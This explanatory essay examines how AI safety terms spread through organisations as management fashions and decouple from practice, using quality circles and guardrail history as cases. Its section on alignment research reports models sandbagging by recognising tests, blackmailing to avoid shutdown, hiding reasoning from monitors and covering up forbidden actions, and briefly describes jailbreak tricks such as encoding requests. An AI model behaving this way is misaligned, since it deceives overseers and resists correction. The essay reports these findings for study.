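# How AI safety vocabulary spreads through organisations as a management fashion, and what it loses

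## What did the words of AI safety first refer to?

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether people misuse them, they malfunction, or they pursue something their makers never intended. People in the field have built up a vocabulary. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Red teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail. A *guardrail* is any limit on a system, from a software filter to a law. *Responsible AI* is a label for the policies, roles and checks meant to make an organisation's use of AI fair, safe and accountable. Software vendors, consultants, company boards and government departments now use the same words.

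Organisations sometimes adopt these words without the work behind them. In a laboratory, "guardrail" can mean a filter that engineers have attacked thousands of times and whose failure rate they know. In a vendor's catalogue it can mean a product for sale, and in a staff handbook, a sentence forbidding employees to paste customer records into a chatbot. All three are fair uses of the word, and each might do some good, but someone who reads it in a company's annual report can't tell from the word alone which one the company has. Scholars of organisations have theories about this. Management fashion is about why ideas catch on and fade, and decoupling is about the gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. To apply either theory to AI, it helps to know what the words first referred to.

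### What the work consists of

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its alignment team on a web page called *Alignment*. The page separates training work from evaluation and oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a fuller account covering many companies.

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on an enormous body of text, and it learns to imitate nearly all of it, including the parts nobody would want repeated. They then shape its behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the text beforehand, or write attacks on the model and train it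 to withstand them. Human approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour because people make mistakes and enjoy flattery. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that warmly praises a user's haiku without mentioning that the last line has the wrong number of syllables. Outsiders can check, at best, a public specification of how the model should behave and a measured rate of some misbehaviour before and after training.

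Those measurements come from evaluations, which are standardised tests that developers run before release. Some test ordinary skills, and others test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Developers commonly publish the scores in a "system card", along with basic facts about how they trained the model and its limitations.

A genuine alignment test can produce a badly misleading score. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay on studying the inner workings of models, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising a test and at choosing the most ethical option when it saw one. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal for recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

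Red teamers have more freedom than evaluators because they can adapt to the system they are testing. They have put forbidden requests into Morse code or Swahili, which is less common in training data, and split them into pieces that each look innocent. They record the attacks that worked so that developers can run them again after a repair. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Finding no successful attacks proves little. Bengio and colleagues point out that results depend on who was on the team, how many rounds of attack they had and what access they got, so readers learn almost nothing from "we red-teamed it" without those details.

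Monitoring begins after a model is released. Software filters screen what goes into the model and what comes out, other tools look for patterns of abuse across a user's conversations, and in some critical uses a person can override the system's decision. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, lists "guardrails", next to monitoring, as one step in deployment, which is the narrow engineering sense of the word. Monitoring should produce logs, counts of blocked requests and closed accounts, and incident reports. None of these measures is fully reliable, because attackers get around filters and people who supervise machines tend to trust them too much.

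Last, somebody must be able to refuse the development or release of a model. Since 2023 several leading developers have published frameworks of if-then commitments, which require the company to take specified measures if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's framework forbade release at the "high" risk level and required the company to stop development at "critical". NVIDIA's required an independent committee to approve models with the highest risk score. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

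An outsider can look for a threshold that the company published in advance, a named person or body with the power to decide, and a dated decision. Judging whether the decision was good is much harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable, and there are still few outside assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks. Stopping a release is also the most expensive part of the practice, since the company gives up the revenue the release would have earned.

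### An unfinished practice

Work from 2026 shows that researchers are still finding out which kinds of alignment training actually align models, so even the laboratories don't have a finished technique for other organisations to copy.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry, in fictional scenarios, would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models and to see whether the improvement carried over to situations unlike the training. For much of the work they averaged the misbehaviour rate over three kinds of scenario, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average before this training was 22%.

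The researchers first generated scenarios very like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the training answers also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

The team then tried training on conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one) did as much good as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs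 acting well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail.

So some alignment training does carry over. But training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. A score can improve without the behaviour it should measure improving, even when the people producing it are specialists acting in good faith. Kutasov and colleagues are also cautious about their own success, writing that a 0% result is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

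Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), elsewhere in the same company, gave a gloomier view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved towards present-day safety problems. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that particular methods transferred on particular older models and that the most obvious method did not, whereas Lindsey was describing what usually happens. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning (the later, narrower stage of training) can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour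 they learned from beforehand. Knowing that a model has had alignment training is therefore not enough to tell what it learned.

Lindsey also worries about monitoring. Many developers monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also have more unwanted behaviour to catch. Lindsey says the behaviour investigators now have to explain includes cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

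Progress is quicker where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures with public benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because researchers can use an objective benchmark to test whether a fix works. Other alignment problems, such as supervising a model on tasks that people cannot judge well, have no such benchmark.

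"Aligned" can also be an accurate description of a system today and a poor guide to its successors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A brochure that quoted only the first judgement would be accurate but misleading.

### Two older streams

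The vocabulary comes mainly from two fields, technical AI safety and AI ethics, which were concerned with different things. Technical AI safety is about how a system behaves. It supplied "alignment", "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) and tests for dangerous capabilities. "Red teaming" also came through this field, though AI researchers borrowed it from military and computer-security practice. AI ethics is about people and institutions: who builds a system, whom it treats unfairly and who is responsible for the damage. It supplied "responsible AI" and much of the talk of fairness, accountability and transparency. "Guardrail" has a complicated history and belongs wholly to neither field.

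Ethics has the longer history in organisations. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) traces it through corporate social responsibility and computer ethics to engineers in the 1960s and early 1970s who felt their standing as responsible professionals was under threat. In 1970 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted the goal of making technology "a true servant of man". Ruster defines responsible AI as practices that *humans* undertake to design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems in line with fundamental values. By that definition, an insurer that buys a model from a laboratory can practise responsible AI, but it can hardly do alignment in the researchers' sense because it doesn't train the model.

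The two streams share an ancestor in Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Ruster quotes a 1947 letter in which Wiener declined to publish work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and Shi and colleagues date concern about the risks of intelligent machines to his writing of 1950. The streams have also overlapped since then. Shi and colleagues define the safety of language models as their "responsible development, deployment, and use", and they place social bias and privacy, old concerns of the ethics stream, under "value misalignment". Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, narrowed their scope. Their 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Specialists do not agree on how much the word "safety"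 covers, and its meaning was not fixed before business people began using it.

### Having the word and having the practice

Suppose a company's board approves a policy that staff must test every AI tool before anyone uses it. A year later, employees are using a dozen AI tools, and nobody can produce a test result. The company has adopted testing symbolically, meaning it has taken on the name, policy or office of a practice without the work that would change outcomes. Adoption would be substantive if test results existed, someone with authority had read them, and any tool that failed had been sent back for repair or kept out of use.

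This can happen without anyone at that company being cynical. Perhaps the budget for testers fell through, or each department assumed that another was doing the testing. Tests also cost more and take longer than writing a policy. Ruster cites a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran that found the same pattern in business ethics. Most companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, had adopted ethics codes and policies, which cost little. But they varied greatly in how far they put them into practice, and many of the codes were largely symbolic.

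People can also follow a practice without having a word for it. On the Barwon River in New South Wales, Aboriginal people built the Brewarrina fish traps from stones arranged to work with the flow of the water. Ruster describes the Lore that governed their use, so that people who gathered there kept their obligations to the river and to one another. The traps were a technology with rules for responsible use, thousands of years before anyone needed a label for that. For a modern example, suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic tool against its own past patients before letting doctors rely on it. The hospital is testing an AI system, but it may file the results under "validation" or "procurement", and someone who searched its documents for "red teaming" or "responsible AI" would find nothing.

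## Why do management ideas spread faster than the practices they name?

Organisation scholars were studying the gap between popular management ideas and actual practice decades before companies had AI policies. One of their favourite cases is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. In the early 1980s, American managers were worried about competition from Japanese companies, which used quality circles. Abrahamson (1996) collected figures on the adoption and abandonment of circles in *Management Fashion*. In a New York Stock Exchange survey, nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982. Two researchers estimated that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had done so. According to a later survey, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted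 circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

Writers lost interest just as fast. The number of articles about quality circles in a business database rose sharply in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. Abrahamson also measured the thickness of the yearly proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, and it rose and fell in much the same way.

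A company with one circle in one factory could answer a survey the same way as a company with circles in every department. So the 90% is probably a better measure of how many companies had taken up the idea than of how many had changed how they worked. Still, a boom and bust this quick needs explaining, and most later research on the subject starts from Abrahamson's explanation.

### How an idea comes into fashion

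Abrahamson defined a management fashion as a passing shared belief, spread by *fashion setters*, that some technique leads management progress. The fashion setters are consulting firms, management gurus, business media and business schools, and for AI the list should include software vendors. Because the fashion is a belief about the technique, managers can share it before any of them has tried the technique, and they can lose it while the technique is still working well somewhere.

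Managers need such beliefs because shareholders, customers and staff expect them to choose efficient means to important ends, which Abrahamson called a norm of rationality. Often nobody knows which means are efficient, but a manager can at least use a technique that everybody *believes* to be efficient. People also expect managers to keep finding better techniques, which is a norm of progress. A technique that every company has used for ten years doesn't show progress, however well it works, so managers eventually want another.

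If an insurance company's board asks its chief executive what she is doing about AI risk, she can find out within a week what other insurers call their controls, but it would take her months to find out which controls prevent harm in her own claims department.

Fashion setters earn their living by meeting this demand. Abrahamson divides the fashion-setting process into four stages: creation, selection, processing and dissemination. He took this outline from research on books, records and films, where industries stand between the artists and the audience.

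Managers may create most techniques themselves while solving their own problems, though consultants and gurus also invent techniques or rediscover forgotten ones. Fashion setters then select a few to promote. At first they have only a vague idea of what managers want, and they learn from what sells. Abrahamson compared this to car design in the 1980s, when buyers liked cars with rounded bodies and designers made the next year's model even rounder. He conceded that "virtually nothing is known" about how fashion setters choose. This is a large gap in the theory, because a good technique might lose out at this stage to one that is merely easy to sell.

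Processing means writing the *rhetoric*, the public case for the technique. The writer has to convince managers that their organisation is falling short in some important way and that this technique is the most efficient remedy. Some writers frighten their readers, and others cite careful research. The case for job enrichment, an earlier fashion for giving workers more varied and responsible jobs, rested on a solid body of studies. The case for quality circles was sometimes only that Japanese companies had used them during Japan's economic miracle, so American companies that adopted them could expect an American one. The writer must also make the technique look new, and some do this by presenting old ideas as new inventions.

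Then the fashion setters send the rhetoric back to managers through magazines, books and conferences. Scholars do not always lead this process. A 1988 study of writing about "corporate culture" by Barley, Meyer and Gash suggested that the popular management press had shaped the academic articles, rather than the reverse.

Abrahamson described management fashion as a race. Consultants who bring out last year's idea look behind the times, so waiting two years to see whether a technique works is bad for their business, even though they are among the people best placed to find out. Suppose a hospital's engineers develop a good way of checking a diagnostic tool against past patients' records. A consultant can turn their idea into a presentation within a month and sell it to a bank. The bank would still have to assemble its own records, hire testers and decide what error rate would make it withdraw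 a tool.

### Is "fashion" just a sneer?

Calling a management idea a fashion can sound like contempt from people who have never run an organisation. Abrahamson tried to prevent that impression. He argued that managers adopt fashions partly for social and psychological reasons, such as frustration, boredom and a wish to look better than other companies, but also because technical and economic changes, like Japanese competition, have left them with real problems. He also pointed out that companies were laying off thousands of employees in the name of "re-engineering", so fashions could hardly be trivial.

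Abrahamson (1996), in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, sorted the responses to his work on management fashion into two classes. Some readers were indignant at the suggestion that psychology influenced which innovations became popular. Others congratulated him on exposing unethical consultants. He thought both groups had missed his point that fashions deserve serious study because they involve more than psychology.

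In *Management knowledge in the mirror*, Lilley and Parker (2016) argued that research on management fashions had itself become fashionable, and that the academics who wrote it were separating "mere fashion" from sound science without asking whether fashion had influenced their own judgement. Those academics also had an interest in the answer, since scholars stand to lose authority over management knowledge as gurus gain it. An AI researcher who dismisses a company's "guardrails" as a fad could face the same criticism.

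The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to use the word "fashion" narrowly, to describe how belief in an idea spreads. A fashion may or may not be a good idea, and some fashions, such as job enrichment, had good research behind them.

### Enthusiasm first, evidence later

Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in another article called *Management Fashion*, returned to quality circles to study how writing about them changed as their popularity rose and fell. While the circles were gaining popularity, the writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned. The careful, qualified articles came when popularity was already falling. Different kinds of promoter also started and stopped promoting the circles at different times, which helps explain why some fashions last longer than others.

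So the best advice about quality circles reached managers after many of them had stopped listening. Abrahamson and Fairchild saw this as superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. For example, a manager might introduce quality circles in a year when sales happen to recover, credit the circles and tell a conference about it. Quality circles are only one case, though, and Abrahamson and Fairchild concluded that a historically unique combination of forces triggers each fashion, so we should not expect talk about AI safety to follow the same curve year by year.

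The vocabulary changes from one management technique to the next. A business database contains 12,174 abstracts from January 1971 to August 2000 on five techniques for managing employees: management by objectives, job enrichment, quality circles, total quality management and business process reengineering. In these abstracts, techniques that came directly after one another had on average about 65% of their vocabulary in common, measured as a proportion of the smaller vocabulary, while techniques further apart had about 77% in common. Perhaps managers want to hear that a new technique is unlike the one they have just given up, and writers can reuse older words once people have forgotten them. Five techniques make only ten pairs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

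Writing about management techniques gradually shifted towards control and efficiency, even though each technique looked like a fresh start. Writers on job enrichment used 1.2 words about topics such as structure, measurement and money for every word about topics such as feelings and motivation. The ratio was 1.3 for quality circles, 1.8 for total quality management and 2.2 for reengineering.

If safety vocabulary changes in this way, a company might close its "responsible AI" programme and open an "AI assurance" programme with the same staff and forms. Someone who counted only the older phrase would record a decline that had not happened.

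### One word, many meanings

*Doing research on 'management fashions'* (Madsen and Stenheim, 2013) points out that management ideas have no material part, and that people can interpret and carry them out in many ways. The buyer of a water pump, by contrast, has a limited choice of what to do with it. *What's in a fashion?* (Benders and Van Veen, 2001) introduced the term *interpretative viability* for the vagueness that lets different people adopt one idea while meaning different things by it.

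Vague ideas spread quickly because they give people less to disagree about. Suppose a company's managers meet to approve a plan for "AI guardrails". The head of security expects a filter that blocks malicious prompts, while the head of personnel expects a new page in the staff handbook. Both vote in favour, and they may not discover the misunderstanding until someone requests funding. A plan that specified a filter, a test schedule and a budget would have met more opposition.

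Vagueness can also help the people who apply an idea. A method from a car factory needs changes before it suits a hospital, and a very exact specification would discourage people from making them. Benders and Van Veen defined fashion more broadly than Abrahamson, to include both the temporary burst of talk and the organisational changes that go with it. Their definition can cover an organisation that does something useful under a fashionable label, even if the label's inventor would not recognise the practice.

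### Why organisations come to look alike

Fashion setters can bring an idea to a manager's attention, but pressure from other people often has more influence on whether the manager can ignore it. Institutional theory is about this kind of pressure. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or banks, become so similar. They called the process *isomorphism* and found it paradoxical that managers acting rationally make their organisations more alike by trying to change them. They distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative forms.

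Coercive isomorphism comes from people who can punish an organisation or withhold something it needs. *Decoupling Responsible Management Education* (Rasche and Gilbert, 2014) found it in business schools, where accreditation agencies had begun to ask for evidence that the schools taught ethics and social responsibility. In AI, a large customer might refuse to buy software from any supplier without a written AI policy, and within a year all its suppliers would have one.

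Mimetic isomorphism is imitation, which is most tempting when people are unsure what to do. INSEAD and London Business School were among the first to sign the Principles for Responsible Management Education, a UN-backed initiative, and less famous schools could then follow them. A regional bank that doesn't know what belongs in an AI policy will probably start from a big bank's policy.

Normative isomorphism works through shared ideas of proper conduct, often learned in professional training. If most privacy officers have taken the same course in AI governance, they will set up similar committees wherever they work, without being forced to.

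Similar policies do not prove that organisations adopted them under pressure. Two hospitals might adopt the same test because it catches errors. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a related confusion in the research. The original claim was that organisations grow alike because ideas spread among them, but many researchers reversed it and treated this likeness, called isomorphism, as the cause of the spread. Showing that a company adopted an AI policy under pressure requires evidence that the pressure existed and came before the policy.

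### Policy without practice

Customers and accreditors mostly see documents, job titles and committees, so organisations change these first. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from its daily work. Organisations adopt much of their formal structure because society regards it as the proper way to do things. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whatever their effect on the work. An organisation that conforms to them gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival.

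General rules often fit particular cases badly. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a conventional medical treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Close inspection would only document such misfits. So organisations keep the official structure but let daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. They also make their goals vague (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients") and keep data on results out of sight.

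People keep such an organisation running by assuming that everyone else is doing their job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. For example, a company might have a committee that approves new AI tools. The committee assumes that the vendor has tested each tool, while the vendor assumes that the company will test it on its own data. The directors stop worrying because they know there is a committee. A tool can therefore be approved without anyone having tested it, even though no one has lied.

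Sometimes the people who ignore a policy are right. Meyer and Rowan observed that staff in decoupled organisations often work things out informally. If a policy demands a full risk assessment of every AI tool, staff who skip the spelling checker and spend their time on the tool that screens job applicants break the policy but probably make the company safer.

Decoupling is harder where outsiders can inspect the product. Meyer and Rowan argue that customers and governments can examine every car and condemn a bad one, but that it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. AI safety falls somewhere between the two, because anyone can try to make a public chatbot misbehave, but outsiders can hardly check a developer's judgements about risk before release.

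### Practice without results

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the *policy-practice decoupling* that Meyer and Rowan made famous, in which an organisation has a policy but does not follow it. This becomes harder to get away with as society demands more accountability and transparency. An organisation may then follow its policy faithfully and still fail to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell call this *means-ends decoupling* and consider it both more common and more consequential.

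Suppose a city government requires staff to fill in a forty-question form before they use any AI system, and they always do so honestly. An inspector would find perfect compliance, even though the form has a dozen questions about data storage and none about whether the system wrongly refuses people housing benefit. Specialists can have the same problem: Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a safety test improved the score but little else.

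When the link between means and ends is unclear, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. The city, for example, would very likely add ten questions to the form after its first scandal.

### What early and late adopters did

DiMaggio and Powell also proposed that an innovation spreads in two stages. Early adopters commonly want to improve their performance, but as the innovation spreads, it reaches a threshold beyond which "adoption provides legitimacy rather than improves performance" (quoted in Aksom, 2022, *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*).

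In the same year, 1983, Tolbert and Zucker published the classic evidence for it, a study of how civil service reform spread through American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform made cities hire officials on merit instead of handing out jobs as political favours. Cities adopted it quickly where state law required it and slowly elsewhere. Where it wasn't required, Tolbert and Zucker could predict from a city's characteristics whether it would adopt the reform in the early years, but not later, which suggests that by then cities were adopting it because a proper city was supposed to have it.

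Aksom treats this as the demonstration of DiMaggio and Powell's prediction, but the evidence is indirect. Tolbert and Zucker inferred a motive from a correlation that faded, and the cities that adopted the reform later may have had practical reasons that nobody measured. The date of adoption also doesn't show how fairly a city hired afterwards.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) looked more directly at practice, using survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a programme for improving quality throughout an organisation. Early adopters customised the programme and gained efficiency, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy. Rasche and Gilbert cite the study as evidence that hospitals gained legitimacy from symbolic adoption. This may be a little strong, since a hospital can carry out a standard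 programme in full. The result also complicates the case against vague ideas, because the hospitals that customised the programme were the ones that became more efficient.

Zbaracki (1998) studied total quality management in five organisations to find out how a technique turns into a slogan. Managers heard success stories about the technique and built their own programmes on them. When they described their experience to others, they passed on the successes and left out much of the rest, so the next managers heard an even rosier account. Five organisations are too few to show how common this is, but the study shows how public talk can become badly misleading without anyone making anything up, which a large survey would miss. Accounts of AI safety could be distorted in the same way, because a company that switches off its chatbot filter after six months is unlikely to give a conference talk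 about it.

If AI follows the two-stage pattern, the date a company began red teaming is a clue to its reasons. A company that began early, after an embarrassing failure, probably designed the exercise around that failure, while one that begins once all its competitors have a programme is more likely to use a template. But some companies start late simply because they had no AI to test before, so the date is only weak evidence.

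### When to expect decoupling

Under the same pressure, some organisations change their practices while others only produce documents. Rasche and Gilbert proposed four conditions that make this decoupling likely: scarce resources, internal resistance, competing outside demands and ambiguous demands. They were writing about how business schools, which are on Abrahamson's list of fashion setters, teach ethics and responsibility. By December 2013, 520 schools had signed the Principles for Responsible Management Education. Rasche, Gilbert and a colleague had earlier found that schools had added many courses on these subjects, but that about 75% were electives, detached from core disciplines such as finance and accounting.

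Adding an elective costs a school little, while reworking a whole curriculum takes staff time and training. A school that is short of money may settle for the appearance of change.

Resistance matters most when it comes from people with influence. In one survey, 34% of deans named faculty resistance as an obstacle. A professor with tenure can accept a new syllabus and go on teaching the old one. Rasche and Gilbert also cite a study of companies by Westphal and Zajac, who found that formal structures had little to do with core activities when powerful people had no interest in putting those structures into practice. A software team with a launch deadline might be just as uninterested in an AI review.

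Organisations that face competing demands have to choose between them. When Rasche and Gilbert were writing, none of the widely recognised business school rankings had explicit criteria for responsibility, and the *Financial Times* ranking relied largely on how much graduates' salaries rose. A dean with limited funds had good reason to spend them on the careers office. An AI company whose customers want a safety policy and whose investors want growth faces a similar choice.

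Vague wording helps an idea to spread, but it also protects people who have done nothing about it. Under the Principles, schools should provide "environments that enable effective learning experiences for responsible leadership", and it is hard to imagine what would count as failing to do that. Many of the signatories' progress reports were vague too. Edelman found something similar in 1992 with the American rules on affirmative action, which were so broad that employers could largely decide for themselves what compliance meant. They chose versions that disturbed their existing arrangements as little as possible.

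Rasche and Gilbert drew these conditions from earlier research and did not test them. They add that a school that believes in the cause may do the work even when all four conditions hold, and that a gap between talk and action can close later. An organisation adopting AI could easily meet all four. The list is therefore useful for deciding where to look for policies that aren't carried out, but not for estimating how many there are.

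### Will the words fade or last?

Fashion theorists and institutional theorists agree that organisations adopt ideas partly for appearances, but they disagree about whether those ideas last. Abrahamson, a fashion theorist, argued that beliefs about the best technique must keep changing, because otherwise there would seem to be no progress. Institutional theorists expect a popular practice to become so taken for granted that people can hardly imagine dropping it.

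Aksom tries to reconcile the two. Organisations have to keep up accepted practices while also showing an interest in new ones, so when a fashion ends, the media move on but organisations keep the practice. One of Aksom's examples is Activity-Based Costing, a method of working out what each product really costs. It has almost vanished from the top accounting journals since the late 2000s, but nearly every textbook on cost management still covers it.

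This argument depends on the difference between talking about an idea and using it, and so does the main objection to research on management fashions. Much of that research counts articles, because they are easy to count. Madsen and Stenheim explain that these counts show what consultants, journalists and academics are supplying, but not what organisations do with it. People may discuss a concept widely and hardly use it, or keep using it long after they have stopped discussing it. Surveys reach the users but usually have to treat adoption as a yes-or-no matter, and people may exaggerate in interviews. Researchers would learn most about daily practice by watching people at work, but they have seldom done so because it takes a lot of time and many companies won't let them in.

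A fall in press mentions therefore cannot show that organisations have stopped using an idea. The survey evidence on quality circles, however, shows that most of the large companies that had adopted them gave them up at about the time the press stopped writing about them. That counts against Aksom's claim that ideas stay in use once they have become widely popular. Aksom derives the claim mainly from the premises of institutional theory, and acknowledges that institutional theorists are prone to survival bias because they study the practices that succeeded. Ideas can also become popular again. The number of articles about employee stock ownership rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986.

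Heusinkveld and Benders (2012), in *On sedimentation in management fashion*, suggest that elements of a fashion can remain in an organisation after the fashion passes and affect later attempts at change. For example, a factory that gave up its quality circles might still ask machine operators about defects.

The theories predict different futures for safety vocabulary. If the fashion theorists are right, talk of "responsible AI" will peak and decline. Well-known companies will lose interest in the phrase once obscure ones have adopted it, and consultants will offer a replacement. Budgets and offices that depend on the old phrase will shrink or move to the new one. If the institutional theorists are right, the phrase will become routine. Companies will keep reviewing their AI policies every year and putting AI clauses in their contracts because it would be embarrassing not to, whether or not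 this prevents any harm. Aksom's version combines falling press attention with lasting policies, so a count of press mentions could not distinguish it from plain fashion theory. Researchers would have to check a few years later which companies still had the staff, the tests and the authority to stop a release.

Under either theory, the practices that last may not be the ones that work. Much probably depends on what keeps a practice in place. Quality circles seem to have needed managers' continuing enthusiasm, whereas civil service reform had state law behind it in some places. Attackers will keep breaking into AI systems whatever the business press covers, so companies that lose money to them have a reason to keep red teaming. Fairness checks on a hiring tool have less to sustain them, since applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects seldom find out why.

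## How did "guardrails" come to mean so many things?

"Guardrail" had several meanings long before anyone applied it to AI. Dictionary.com's entry for *guardrail* dates the word to between 1825 and 1835, and Merriam-Webster's gives 1860 as its first known use, both before the car. It could mean a railing beside a staircase or an extra rail laid parallel to a railway track. Americans used "guard rail" both for extra rails that kept a train's wheels on the track and for those that stopped a derailed train from leaving the roadbed.

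Most people now hear "guardrail" and picture the barrier beside a motorway, and political writers borrowed that picture long before software companies did. In March 1993 the *Wall Street Journal* ran "No Guardrails", an editorial by Daniel Henninger on the decline of social norms. According to Hennessey's *No Guardrails* (2023), the paper's opinion staff were still using the headline as shorthand thirty years later. In 2016 David Frum, a former presidential speechwriter, published the essay "The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy", and The Forward discussed it during that year's election campaign in *The Broken Guardrail of Democracy That Let Donald Trump Get This Far*.

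Two years later, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt wrote of "soft" and "hard" guardrails, in a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Democracy's Guardrails*. The hard guardrails were constitutional, while the soft ones were unwritten norms, such as accepting a rival party as legitimate. These norms worked only as long as politicians chose to restrain themselves. By late 2020 the word was so common in American political journalism that an unsigned newsletter, The Informer Post's *Everybody's Saying It*, mocked it as a verbal fad and listed thirteen examples.

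### How the word entered software

Cloud computing had guardrails before chatbots did. In June 2019 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released Control Tower, a service for companies that run many cloud accounts. It came with a "pre-packaged set of guardrails" (Jacob, 2019, *AWS Announces General Availability of AWS Control Tower*). AWS (2021) defined these as high-level rules that automate policy management, and divided them into preventive and detective rules. Preventive rules stop an employee from doing something, while detective rules only report it, for example by warning a company that anyone on the internet can read one of its storage folders.

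AWS later began replacing "guardrail" with "control" in this product to match the rest of the industry, and told customers that the two terms meant the same thing. But *Controls*, another AWS guide to the same line of products, defines a control as a means of reducing or detecting a problem, and a guardrail as the technical implementation of a control.

The chip company NVIDIA brought the word to chatbots on 25 April 2023, when it released NeMo Guardrails, free software that sits between a user and a language model. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) covered the launch that day. NVIDIA's announcement, Cohen's *Right on Track*, described three kinds of guardrail. Topical guardrails stop a customer service chatbot from discussing the weather. Safety guardrails filter out unwanted language and require credible sources, while security guardrails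 let the chatbot connect only to outside applications known to be safe. So from the start the word covered both preventing harm and keeping a chatbot on the company's business. In Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia sets up Guardrails to keep Generative AI on track*, Cohen gave reporters a milder definition than the metaphor suggests, describing a guardrail as "a guide" that helped to keep a conversation on track.

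Competing products appeared within months. A startup called Guardrails AI began in 2023 and raised $7.5 million in its first large round, according to GeekWire's *Guardrails AI, a startup co-founded by Seattle tech vet Diego Oppenheimer*. By February 2024 people were downloading its software more than 10,000 times a month, the company told TMCnet (2024). Amazon previewed its version in November 2023, in AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023), and opened it to all customers the following April, in AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024). Amazon, which retired the word "guardrail" from its cloud rules, thus made it a brand name for its AI filters. In December 2023 Meta released *Llama Guard* (2023), which does a similar job but has "safeguard" in its title. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024)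 also lists products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

Some of the work called "guardrails" was older work under a new name. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) says that the concept builds on research that may not have used the term. This fits Abrahamson's account of management fashion, in which fashion setters have to make a technique look new.

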